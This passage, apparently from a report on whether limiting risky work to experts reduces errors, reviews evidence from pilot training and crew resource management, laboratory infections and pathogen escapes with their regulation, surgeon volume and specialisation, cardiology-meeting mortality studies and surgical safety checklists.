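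Evidence from training is consistent with these results. According to The Air Current, a 2018 study of nearly 10,000 new pilots at American regional airlines found that those with 1,500 flight hours or fewer tended to do better in initial training than those with more. But by then the law admitted pilots with so few hours mainly from the military and aviation degree courses, so the result suggests that structured training can make up for missing hours, not that inexperience is an advantage.

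The FAA's advisory committee took a similar view in its report, *First Officer Qualifications Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2010). Most members wanted first officers to have 1,500 hours but would have counted suitable training towards the total. A coalition of pilots' unions and a group representing air disaster victims dissented.

### Crashes with experienced captains

Several crashes in the 1970s showed that very experienced crews could fail because of how they worked together. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died, the most in any aviation accident. One captain, a senior instructor at the Dutch airline KLM, had begun his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether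 the other aircraft had left the runway, but the captain dismissed the question and continued.

The next year, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. His first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level, but neither insisted that he act on it. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB recommended that captains learn to involve their crews and that other crew members learn to be more assertive.

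NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United introduced a training programme in 1981. Airlines first called this training cockpit resource management and later crew resource management, or CRM. It teaches captains to brief the crew, ask for concerns and share out the work so somebody is always watching the flight path. It teaches first officers to state a problem plainly, propose a solution and, if the captain does not respond and the danger is immediate, take control. Crews practise on complete simulated flights and then review how they worked together.

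The FAA's 1990 rule on airline training, *Advanced Qualification Program*, identified crew resource management (CRM) skills as a gap in existing courses, and by the late 1990s American airlines had to teach them. CRM gives junior pilots more power to check senior ones without changing who may fly. Like the rule that let any sailor halt operations on an aircraft carrier's deck, it makes better use of the people already present.

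There is reasonable evidence that the training changes behaviour. In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of CRM programmes and found that participants generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators. In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Many of the underlying studies were small, and some lacked a control group.

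The effect on accidents is much less certain. Every large American airline adopted the training, so there is no untrained group for comparison, and accidents are too rare to show a difference between courses. Over the same years, airlines gained better simulators, ground-proximity warnings and confidential incident reporting. A famous case in favour is United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa in 1989. The captain accepted help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, and the crew steered with the engines. The aircraft broke up as it landed at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain credited CRM, though nobody can know how an untrained crew would have done.

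Training did not completely solve the problem. When the FAA reviewed airline and charter accidents from 2001 to 2010, it still found poor crew resource management and monitoring. The NTSB again asked for assertiveness training for first officers after the Colgan crash, more than 30 years after the crash near Portland.

### Who was flying, and with whom

In 1994 the NTSB published a study of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 that the crew's actions caused or contributed to. The captain was at the controls in more than 80 percent of them, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error.

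A likely explanation is that captains readily correct first officers, but first officers hesitate to correct captains. Captains also tend to take over in bad weather, which would put them at the controls in more accidents even if every first officer spoke up. The NTSB's figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that having the most senior person at the controls did not guarantee safety.

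The NTSB also looked at how long the pilots had flown together. It had this information for about fifteen accidents, of which 73 percent happened on the crew's first day as a pair. If crews typically stay together for three days, about a third of flights should fall on the first day, so the first day had about twice its expected share of accidents, though the sample is very small.

The later study of 50 accidents only partly repeats these results. Captains were flying in 45 percent of the accidents, so the earlier pattern had disappeared. That could reflect better training, but the later study also included accidents that the crew did not cause. Of the 46 accidents with data on the current trip, 54 percent happened on the crew's first day together. Boss and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar crews are more dangerous. But first-day flights were not more common among the accidents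 blamed on pilots than among the others (p = 0.92), as they should be if unfamiliarity leads crews to make mistakes. Boss and colleagues also conclude that most crews were on their first pairing ever, but in their data this was true of 11 of 24 crews, or 46 percent.

The best-known experiment on familiarity began as a study of fatigue. In 1986 Clayton Foushee and colleagues at NASA reported on 20 two-pilot airline crews who flew the same trip in a simulator. Bad weather forced them to abandon a landing, and a hydraulic failure then complicated the diversion to another airport. Half the crews had just finished a demanding three-day trip, and the researchers expected them to do worse than the other half, who had just had several days off.

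The crews that had slept less and felt more fatigued made fewer serious errors than the rested crews. Most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying together, while most of the rested crews had not. The difference in performance became clearer when the researchers regrouped the crews by whether they had recently flown together. Crews that had done so talked more about what they were doing and acknowledged each other's remarks more often, and their first officers were more willing to question the captain.

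The sample of twenty crews was small, and the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar crews only after the original result had surprised them. The familiar crews had also just had three days of flying practice, which may explain part of their advantage. The experiment included no tired crews of strangers to compare with rested ones, so it does not show that fatigue is harmless. But all the pilots were qualified airline pilots, so their licences would not have revealed the differences between the crews.

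## What does the record of pathogen research show?

Governments restrict work with dangerous pathogens by grading both the microbe and the laboratory. Risk group 1 contains microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*, and risk group 4 contains those that can kill and spread quickly, such as the Ebola virus (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*). *Salmonella* is in group 2, and the SARS virus and the anthrax bacterium are in group 3.

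Higher biosafety levels require more training, but they also put more equipment between the worker and the microbe, so a low infection rate at level 4, the highest level, need not be due to expertise. At level 1, people work on an open bench. Level 2 restricts entry and adds ventilated cabinets for tasks that could spray droplets. Level 3 laboratories keep air flowing inwards, and at level 4 staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in sealed cabinets.

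### Infections and escapes

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from containment. The cases come from a search of journals, databases and online reports.

| Risk group of the pathogen | Infections | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 (81.2%) | 3 (18.8%) |
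| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 (3.9%) | 0 |
| 3 | 39 (12.6%) | 12 (75.0%) |
| 4 | 3 (1.0%) | 1 (6.3%) |
| Not assigned | 4 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Total | 309 | 16 |

Most infections came from microbes that hospitals and teaching laboratories handle every day. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that people may be less careful with group 2 microbes, and that strict rules for groups 3 and 4 limit how many people could catch those microbes. If the second explanation is right, restriction prevents infections by exposing fewer people, whether or not the people allowed to do the work are more careful.

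One *Salmonella* outbreak has a large influence on these figures. It infected 109 people across 38 American states, mostly students in microbiology classes and employees of clinical laboratories, along with some children who lived with them. Without that outbreak, group 2 would account for 71 percent of infections, and the share caused by procedural error would fall from 69.3 percent to a little over half.

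"Procedural error" includes individual mistakes, such as sniffing a culture dish, but also poor training and the wrong protective equipment, which are often a manager's responsibility. Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, add that senior staff contribute to errors when they ignore workers' concerns or make workers afraid to report an incident.

Most of the escapes happened at specialist institutions. Eleven came from research or university laboratories and four from vaccine plants. The largest began in 2019 at a plant in Lanzhou, China, that made *Brucella* vaccine for animals. The plant used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live bacteria to people downwind. Officials counted 10,528 infections, about 34 times the review's total of 309 laboratory infections, but reported no deaths.

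A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covers 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227 and five. Nobody has counted laboratory workers or experiments worldwide, so neither review gives a rate per worker or per experiment, and the totals cannot show which kind of laboratory is safer. The difference in the proportion of infected people who died, 2.9 percent in research laboratories and 2.2 percent in clinical ones, could be due to chance.

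Some evidence favours high containment. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 81 killed someone and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. Deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the microbe was, while outbreaks depended more on how people worked. Laboratories with higher containment had better outcomes after statistical adjustment. But differences in reporting could explain part of that result. If high-containment laboratories report harmless incidents and others report only serious ones, high-containment laboratories will seem better at preventing harm after an incident.

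### Canada's licensed laboratories

Canada has better data because every facility that works with microbes in risk group 2 or above needs a licence and must report exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed incidents among 1,052 licences in 2024, or 67.5 per 1,000. Between 2016 and 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 incidents a year per 1,000 licences, compared with 11.5 for private businesses. But a licence can belong to a small firm or a large government laboratory, and the regulator does not collect staff numbers, so the comparison is a poor measure of the risk to each worker.

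The data on experience are also inconclusive. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024. The 36 who became infected had a median of 4.5 years of laboratory experience, compared with 8.0 years for the others, but the statistical effect was negligible. The study included only people who had been exposed, so it cannot show whether experienced people are exposed less often.

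*Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents* (El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues, 2022) found no link between experience and the monthly number of incidents. The test was weak because it had only 57 monthly observations and used the median experience of everyone exposed each month. That median could hide a novice among several experienced people.

Laboratories sometimes receive dangerous pathogens they did not request. In 2023, 11 people at a Canadian hospital laboratory inhaled *Brucella melitensis*, a group 3 bacterium that the laboratory did not know it had. Tran and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 reports describes technicians who opened cultures on an ordinary bench before identifying what was growing in them. Restricting who may keep *Brucella* does little to prevent such accidents. Handling every unidentified culture in a ventilated cabinet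 would prevent more of them.

Mandatory reporting did not catch everything either. Nafees and colleagues mention an on-site inspection that uncovered unreported exposures going back to 2016.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In early April 1979, workers at a secret Soviet anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and released spores over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

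Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that a worker left a note about the filter but a supervisor did not copy it into the logbook. The next shift then started the machines. If his second-hand account is right, the immediate cause was one supervisor's lapse. But workers had already complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance checks, so poor maintenance and management were the deeper causes.

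Secrecy probably increased the harm, although it was not the reason the filter was missing. Officers at the plant did not inform city officials, even though inhaled anthrax must be treated early. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the accident 13 years later.

### The SARS escapes, 2003–2004

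The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next ten months, the virus infected six people at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

A graduate student in Singapore caught SARS while working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with the SARS virus. Nobody else caught the disease. The student had received too little training for a level 3 laboratory, so a lack of individual skill was part of the cause. Investigators also found missing or defective equipment, poor records and faulty air filters, which were the institution's responsibility.

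In the Taipei case, a military research scientist found a leaking waste bag in his level 4 laboratory in December 2003, while he was hurrying to leave for a conference. He disinfected the spill inadequately and without the proper protective equipment, then flew to Singapore. He made these mistakes out of haste rather than ignorance, but management contributed. World Health Organization investigators found shifts of 12 to 14 hours and no procedure for reporting incidents.

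Four people were independently infected with SARS at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. In February 2004, a student failed to kill the virus in a sample and contaminated the electron microscope room, where a second student caught it. The institute had never verified that the chemical solution it used to kill the virus worked. A third student, who did not work with SARS, fell ill in March. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people.

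Management was the main cause of the Beijing outbreak, and secrecy may have made it worse. The two students infected in February went to hospital that month, but officials did not identify their cases until May. Dhawan and colleagues suspect the institute knew earlier. A prompt report might have led the institute to stop the work before the third student fell ill.

### Pirbright, 2007

Pirbright, in southern England, was the only site in Britain authorised to keep the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. It housed a government research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial. In summer 2007, partly treated waste leaked from a damaged pipe between Merial's plant and the institute's treatment works. Construction vehicles probably carried contaminated mud past nearby farms. The virus infected 278 animals on eight premises, farmers had to cull 1,578 animals, and the losses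 came to about £200 million.

This escape resulted from poor maintenance and management, not from secrecy or poor laboratory technique. People at the site had known about the damaged pipes for years, but the organisations had not agreed who should pay for repairs. The government department that inspected the site was also a major customer of the institute. Concentrating the virus at one site left fewer places from which it could escape, but it also made two organisations dependent on the same drains.

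### Material that was supposed to be dead

Several other accidents began when experts wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a licensed American manufacturer, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. It severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10. The Swedish researcher Sven Gard had warned that the method of killing the virus was unreliable, but Jonas Salk, who developed the vaccine, did not change it. Vaccine from a second manufacturer, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio, and the report on them remained confidential.

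Between the late 1930s and early 1970s, incompletely inactivated vaccines also caused repeated outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease of horses and people. After manufacturers switched to a weakened strain in 1973, the outbreaks stopped for nearly 20 years. Like the narrow vessels in nuclear plants, the safer strain protected people even when somebody made a mistake.

### The American select agent rules

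The United States strictly regulates several dozen pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that could serve as weapons. Congress first regulated their shipment in 1996, after a man bought plague bacteria by mail. After the attacks of 2001, it extended the rules to anyone who kept select agents. Laboratories must now register, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions. Since 2012, laboratories have also had to keep checking that staff who work with the most dangerous agents are suitable.

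The amount of work grew as the vetting became stricter. Federal spending on defence against biological weapons rose steeply after 2001. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2009 that the number of registered level 3 laboratories had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. If each new laboratory did as much work as the old ones, the rules would have had to cut the accident rate by about 70 percent to keep the number of accidents steady.

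Nobody has shown that the expanded rules reduced accidents. Laboratories had no general duty to report releases before then, so there is no reliable earlier count for comparison. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla et al., 2025) cites the programme as proof that strict regulation reduces incidents, but it does not compare regulated laboratories with unregulated ones. In its data, the United States has more incidents than any other country, 162 since 1974, though that may only mean that Americans report more.

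Registered laboratories with vetted staff still had serious accidents. In 2014 a bioterrorism-preparedness laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax bacteria that it had not properly killed to colleagues with less protection. The next year it emerged that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax spores labelled as dead. Nobody fell ill in either case. Material that a laboratory declares dead is largely exempt from the rules on dangerous pathogens, so a single wrong declaration removed live bacteria from those controls. In 2017 regulators began to require laboratories to prove that their methods of killing pathogens work.

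Registration also cannot cover microbes nobody knows about. In 2014, staff moving laboratories at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. Congress designed the rules mainly to prevent theft and attack, so they leave out *Salmonella* and most of the other group 2 microbes that caused the recorded infections.

Vetting researchers also has limited value against misuse. In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's research institute in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted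 expert. Stricter checks began after the attacks, but Ivins kept working at the institute for years under them. Vetting can exclude people with a known record, but it is much less able to detect the intentions of someone without one.

### Community laboratories

Since about 2010, amateurs have run shared laboratories where the public can do biology experiments. Critics fear that people without professional training will have more accidents. The record shows very little evidence of this, but it also includes very little amateur work with dangerous microbes. Most community laboratories work at biosafety level 1, with yeast, harmless *E. coli* and DNA from food or plants.

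In Blacksell and colleagues' review, none of the 15 escapes for which the type of facility is known came from a community laboratory. In Canada, amateurs need a licence to use group 2 microbes, like everyone else. The regulator lists "do-it-yourself biology" as a separate sector, but the study of 1,058 exposed people assigns all of them to other sectors. However, Canadian figures leave out exposures to group 1 microbes, which amateurs normally use. An amateur who caught a mild infection at an unlicensed laboratory would probably not appear in any record.

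The best-known safety failure involved gene-editing kits that an American company sold to hobbyists. The kits were supposed to contain a harmless laboratory strain, but in 2017 authorities in Bavaria found disease-causing bacteria in them, some resistant to antibiotics. European health officials judged the risk of infection to be low, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The buyers' skill had nothing to do with the contamination, though a trained microbiologist might have been more likely to notice it.

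Students are a better guide to what could happen if amateurs handled real pathogens. The *Salmonella* outbreak showed that beginners could catch a group 2 microbe in class and that it could reach children at home. The microbe also infected employees of clinical laboratories, so training did not fully protect people. There is a good case for using harmless strains, at least with beginners, because a teacher can often demonstrate the same technique with a microbe that would do little damage if a student forgot to wash.

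### Restrictions up to 2026

Countries still differ greatly in what they restrict. Canada's licensing rule, still in force in September 2026, covers far more microbes than the American select agent list. Ross and Harper found that most countries did not require laboratories to record or report containment breaches. They doubt that tighter regulation would help where nobody enforces it, and note a severe shortage of people trained to assess biological risks.

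The main dispute in the United States is about which experiments even well-qualified scientists should do. It centres on gain-of-function research, which in this debate means experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say this work can help scientists recognise and prepare for dangerous strains. Opponents argue that a single escape could cause a pandemic.

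An accidental release is hard to dismiss as the source of an influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977. The strain closely resembled viruses from 1949 and 1950, as if it had been kept in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues attribute it to an accidental release, probably during vaccine work, while Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues call that a hypothesis. The origin of COVID-19 is also unresolved. The World Health Organization's advisers consider spread from animals the best-supported explanation but have not ruled out a laboratory accident, because they lack some of the information they requested.

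The American government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, and allowed them again with special review in December 2017. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement policy. Their 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without one. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research funding for up to five years. A funding ban does not cover laboratories that pay for their own work, so Trump also asked for a plan to cover private research.

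Unlike vetting, this approach reduces the amount of hazardous work and tries to rule out the experiments whose failure would do the most harm. It would prevent accidents by excellent scientists as well as careless ones, provided the work did not move elsewhere, but it would also prevent scientists from learning what those experiments could have taught them.

In January 2025 American regulators removed three species of *Brucella* from the select agent list, partly because the restrictions had made it harder to develop vaccines and tests for livestock. One of the three was *B. melitensis*, the bacterium that the 11 hospital workers in Canada had inhaled.

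## Do specialists, star teams or mixed teams make fewer errors?

Hospitals bill for each operation and record whether the patient lived, so researchers can compare death rates among specialists' patients with those among patients of surgeons who perform the same operation only occasionally. All of these surgeons are licensed, so the comparison concerns restricting operations further, to specialists within the profession. Deaths are an indirect measure of error, because some patients die after flawless surgery and others survive a mistake. Researchers can't calculate a comparable accident rate for laboratory work, because nobody knows how many hours workers spend with dangerous microbes.

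### Surgeons who operate often

In *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (2003), John Birkmeyer and colleagues studied 474,108 patients who had one of eight heart, artery or cancer operations in 1998 or 1999. All were covered by Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. For all eight operations, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon seldom performed the operation, even after adjustment for differences between patients. Their odds of death were 1.24 times those of patients whose surgeons performed the operation often for lung surgery, and 3.61 times for pancreatic surgery. If 4 percent of patients died under surgeons who performed the operation often, those ratios would mean about 5 percent and 13 percent died under surgeons who seldom did.

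Hospitals that perform an operation often also have lower death rates, partly because their surgeons perform it often. Surgeon volume accounted for all of the difference in death rates between high- and low-volume hospitals for aortic-valve replacement, 55 percent for pancreatic surgery and 24 percent for lung surgery. The rest presumably comes from other advantages of high-volume hospitals, such as experienced nurses and better intensive care.

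A busy general surgeon may perform an operation more often than a specialist with a small practice, so volume and specialisation need separate measures. Sahni, Dalton and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States*, measured specialisation as the share of a surgeon's work made up of one type of operation. For six of the eight operations they studied, patients of more specialised surgeons were less likely to die, even after allowing for how many of those operations the surgeon performed.

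The benefit is small or absent in some other studies. In *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures*, a meta-analysis, surgeons who treated more hip fractures did not have significantly fewer deaths in hospital. Even for pancreatic surgery, newer estimates of the benefit are smaller. *Comparison of Mortality Risk With Different Surgeon and Hospital Operative Volumes* (2022) analysed the records of 9,136 Medicare patients as if a trial had assigned them to surgeons. In one comparison, 90-day mortality was 5.2 percent with higher-volume surgeons and 7.9 percent with lower-volume ones. In another, set up differently, the rates were 7.2 and 7.8 percent. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped in both. The 1,358 surgeons averaged fewer than seven eligible patients each over nearly five years, too few to judge most of them individually.

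### Practice or reputation

Surgeons may improve with practice, or good surgeons may attract more patients. Luft, Bunker and Enthoven raised both possibilities in *Should operations be regionalized?* (1979). They thought the data supported concentrating certain operations in fewer hospitals whichever explanation was right.

Choosing a busy hospital is good advice for a patient, but the reason busy hospitals do better matters more when setting a minimum number of operations. Suppose practice adds nothing and large hospitals are busy only because they are good. Sending patients from a poor small hospital to a good large one would still save lives. Merging two mediocre hospitals to reach the minimum would save none, and the rule would close a small hospital with excellent results.

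To separate the explanations, researchers need surgeons whose caseload changes for reasons unrelated to their skill. Subramaniam Ramanarayanan (2008), in *Does Practice Make Perfect*, studied heart surgeons who gained patients when a colleague left. He found that the additional operations lowered their patients' mortality. However, comparisons of the same newly trained heart surgeons over time give no persuasive evidence that recent or accumulated practice reduced deaths. Practice probably explains part of the pattern, but how much is unsettled.

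### What happened when countries centralised

A minimum-volume rule bars hospitals from performing an operation if they do fewer than a set number, for instance by denying them payment for it (*Development of a core outcome set for studies on centralization*, 2026). Such a rule restricts which hospitals may operate and so concentrates operations in fewer of them.

Britain centralised surgery for cleft lip and palate after a 1998 review found it spread across more than fifty hospitals. According to *Comparison of secondary surgery before and after centralisation of cleft services* (2025), the share of patients who needed no further corrective surgery rose from 45 percent to 67 percent. Centralisation may not explain all of the increase, because the reform also brought minimum training standards, common treatment guidelines and continuing audits, and surgeons may have changed their minds about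 when a second operation was worthwhile.

The same paper describes a programme in which heart surgery teams in northern New England shared their results and visited one another's hospitals. Mortality fell by 24 percent within two years, although no units were closed. This suggests that some of the gain from centralising cleft surgery could have come from audits and shared standards.

Centralisation can also change which patients have surgery, so complication rates can rise even when care improves. Sweden centralised curative surgery for penile cancer in 2015. *Lymph node surgery after centralization of penile cancer care in Sweden* (2026) reports that more men then had the recommended lymph-node operations. Complications of one sampling procedure became more common, perhaps because surgeons now offered it to older and sicker men. Several complications became less common among men who had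 more extensive operations.

*Gastric cancer surgery centralization under scrutiny* (Mantziari, Bencivenga and Rouvelas, 2026) reports lower mortality after stomach cancer surgery at high-volume hospitals in Switzerland and Italy. Swiss university and high-volume hospitals were better at saving patients who developed complications, which depends on ward staff and intensive care as well as the surgeon. In Japan, the hospital's volume mattered more than the surgeon's own. But for emergency repairs of a torn aorta in Britain, *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection* linked lower mortality to busier surgeons but not to busier hospitals.

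Thresholds are hard to set. Mantziari and colleagues note that a recent review proposed 100 stomach operations a year, although most of the studies it covered set the cutoff for a high-volume hospital between 9 and 25. *Evaluation of the Quality of Results of Lung Cancer Surgery in France* (2025) simulated a minimum of 100 lung operations a year. Only 44 of France's 171 lung cancer surgery hospitals would have remained, and patients would have avoided 477 severe complications or deaths. The estimate depends on the remaining hospitals keeping their good results while taking on the other hospitals' patients.

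Randomised tests of specialist centres are rare. Europa Group's *Cardiogenic shock and cardiac arrest* summarises one of them, the ARREST trial, which Patterson and colleagues published in 2023. London ambulance crews took people they had revived from cardiac arrest either to a specialist centre or to the nearest emergency department. About 63 percent died within 30 days in both groups. The trial did not include patients with signs of the type of heart attack that needs an immediate procedure, who most obviously need a specialist. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that specialist centres always save lives.

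### Skill that surgeons cannot take with them

*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations performed in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995 by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals, which allowed the researchers to compare the same surgeon in different teams.

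Huckman and Pisano found no clear evidence that a surgeon's practice at one hospital helped patients at another, which suggests that surgical skill does not belong entirely to the surgeon. When a surgeon's recent volume at a hospital was one standard deviation higher, the predicted risk of death there was 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 1.8 percent. The same increase in volume at other hospitals lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant. In one case, which they chose because it was extreme, 0.7 percent of a surgeon's patients died at his main hospital and 6.8 percent died at another. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, his death rate at the second hospital was still five times as high.

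One explanation is familiarity, since a bypass also needs an anaesthetist, nurses and technicians, and people who often work together need to say less to each other. Another is that surgeons who bring in many patients may have the influence to get the hospital's best staff. Huckman and Pisano tried to separate the two by adjusting for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. The number of operations a surgeon did at the same hospital still mattered, but its advantage over the number done elsewhere was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), therefore calls its evidence for familiarity preliminary.

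Later evidence also suggests that teams do better when their members have worked together before. In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2021) measured how much doctors performing two heart procedures had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience was associated with 10 to 14 percent fewer deaths within 30 days. The result resembles NASA's simulator finding that pilots who had just flown together made fewer serious errors.

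Individual skill still matters. In the Pennsylvania data, surgeons with a poor record across all their hospitals in one quarter tended to do badly in the next. But licences are granted to individuals, and testing individuals measures only the part of their performance that stays the same when they change workplaces. An organisation that recruits the best people from elsewhere may get worse results at first than their records would lead it to expect. Huckman and Pisano estimated that treating every patient at their surgeon's main hospital would prevent about 12 of Pennsylvania's 598 yearly bypass deaths without changing who was allowed to operate.

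### When the cardiologists are away

Thousands of cardiologists leave their hospitals for a few days each year to attend national meetings. Jena, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality and Treatment Patterns Among Patients Hospitalized With Acute Cardiovascular Conditions*, expected more patients to die on those days. They compared Medicare patients admitted during two annual meetings between 2002 and 2011 with patients admitted on the same days of the week in the three weeks before and after. At major teaching hospitals, high-risk patients had these adjusted death rates within 30 days:

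| Condition | Meeting days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| Cardiac arrest | 59.1% | 69.4% |
| Heart attack | 39.2% | 38.5% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Low-risk patients at teaching hospitals did equally well on both kinds of day, and outcomes at other hospitals generally did not differ either.

Patients do not choose when their heart stops, and admissions did not fall during the meetings. The two groups of patients were similar in age, sex, race and most existing illnesses. Jena and colleagues also found no such pattern where cardiologists' absence should not matter. Heart patients did no better during meetings of cancer, digestive or orthopaedic specialists, and patients with hip fractures or intestinal bleeding did no better during cardiology meetings. These checks make it less likely that hidden differences between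 the patients explain the result.

Jena and colleagues suggest three other explanations but cannot separate them with their data. The doctors who stay behind may practise differently from those who travel. Doctors may attempt fewer risky procedures, some of which do frail patients more harm than good. Or the hospital may postpone routine appointments, leaving more time for the sickest patients. One finding supports the second explanation: heart attack patients were less likely to have a blocked artery opened during meetings (20.8 percent compared with 28.2 percent), yet their death rate was no higher. But the researchers found no drop in the procedures they could measure among patients with heart failure or cardiac arrest, the two groups in which deaths fell.

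*Acute Myocardial Infarction Mortality During Dates of National Interventional Cardiology Meetings*, a follow-up by Jena, Olenski and colleagues (2018), makes the second explanation less likely for heart attacks. During a yearly meeting of the specialists who open arteries, 15.4 percent of heart attack patients at teaching hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 16.7 percent on other days. Doctors performed the procedure about as often during the meeting as on other days, and the difference in deaths was largest among patients who did not have it. The specialists who attended had published three times as many papers as those who stayed and performed 86 procedures a year compared with 63, but their absence did not measurably harm patients.

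Both results need caution. The larger difference in the first study is based on 388 high-risk heart failure patients admitted during meetings. Of these, 66 died, compared with about 96 expected at the death rate of other days. The difference in the second study was barely statistically significant. Neither study established which doctors treated which patients. The doctors who stayed were all qualified, so the studies compare one mix of qualified doctors with another and don't show that novices could replace specialists.

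The results differ for injured patients, who often cannot wait. *The conference effect* (Jenkins, Painter and colleagues, 2019) found no overall change in deaths at trauma centres during surgeons' meetings. But in one of several subgroups, centres that the American College of Surgeons had not verified, the death rate from penetrating injuries such as stab and gunshot wounds rose from 11.6 to 15.9 percent. *Survival outcomes after traumatic brain injury during national academic meeting days* found no significant difference in Japan. If the American result is real, it suggests that surgeons' absence matters most at hospitals less able to cover for them.

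### A checklist for the whole team

A checklist is intended to prevent errors without excluding anyone. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, ask about allergies and antibiotics, count sponges and instruments, and introduce themselves by name and role. The introductions are meant to make it easier for a nurse to interrupt a surgeon later.

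Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Observers also checked for omissions in six basic safety steps. Teams completed all six in 34 percent of operations before the checklist and 57 percent afterwards.

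Ontario then required its hospitals to report their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

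Several things could account for the difference:

- **Use.** The eight pilot hospitals had local leaders who introduced the checklist and trained staff, and observers who watched the operations. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but nobody checked whether teams had held the conversations or merely ticked the boxes.
- **Room for improvement.** Ontario's death rate was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate after they adopted the checklist. In the pilot's high-income hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which was not significant.
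- **Design.** The pilot had no hospitals without the checklist for comparison, so other improvements, or the effect of being watched, could explain part of its result.
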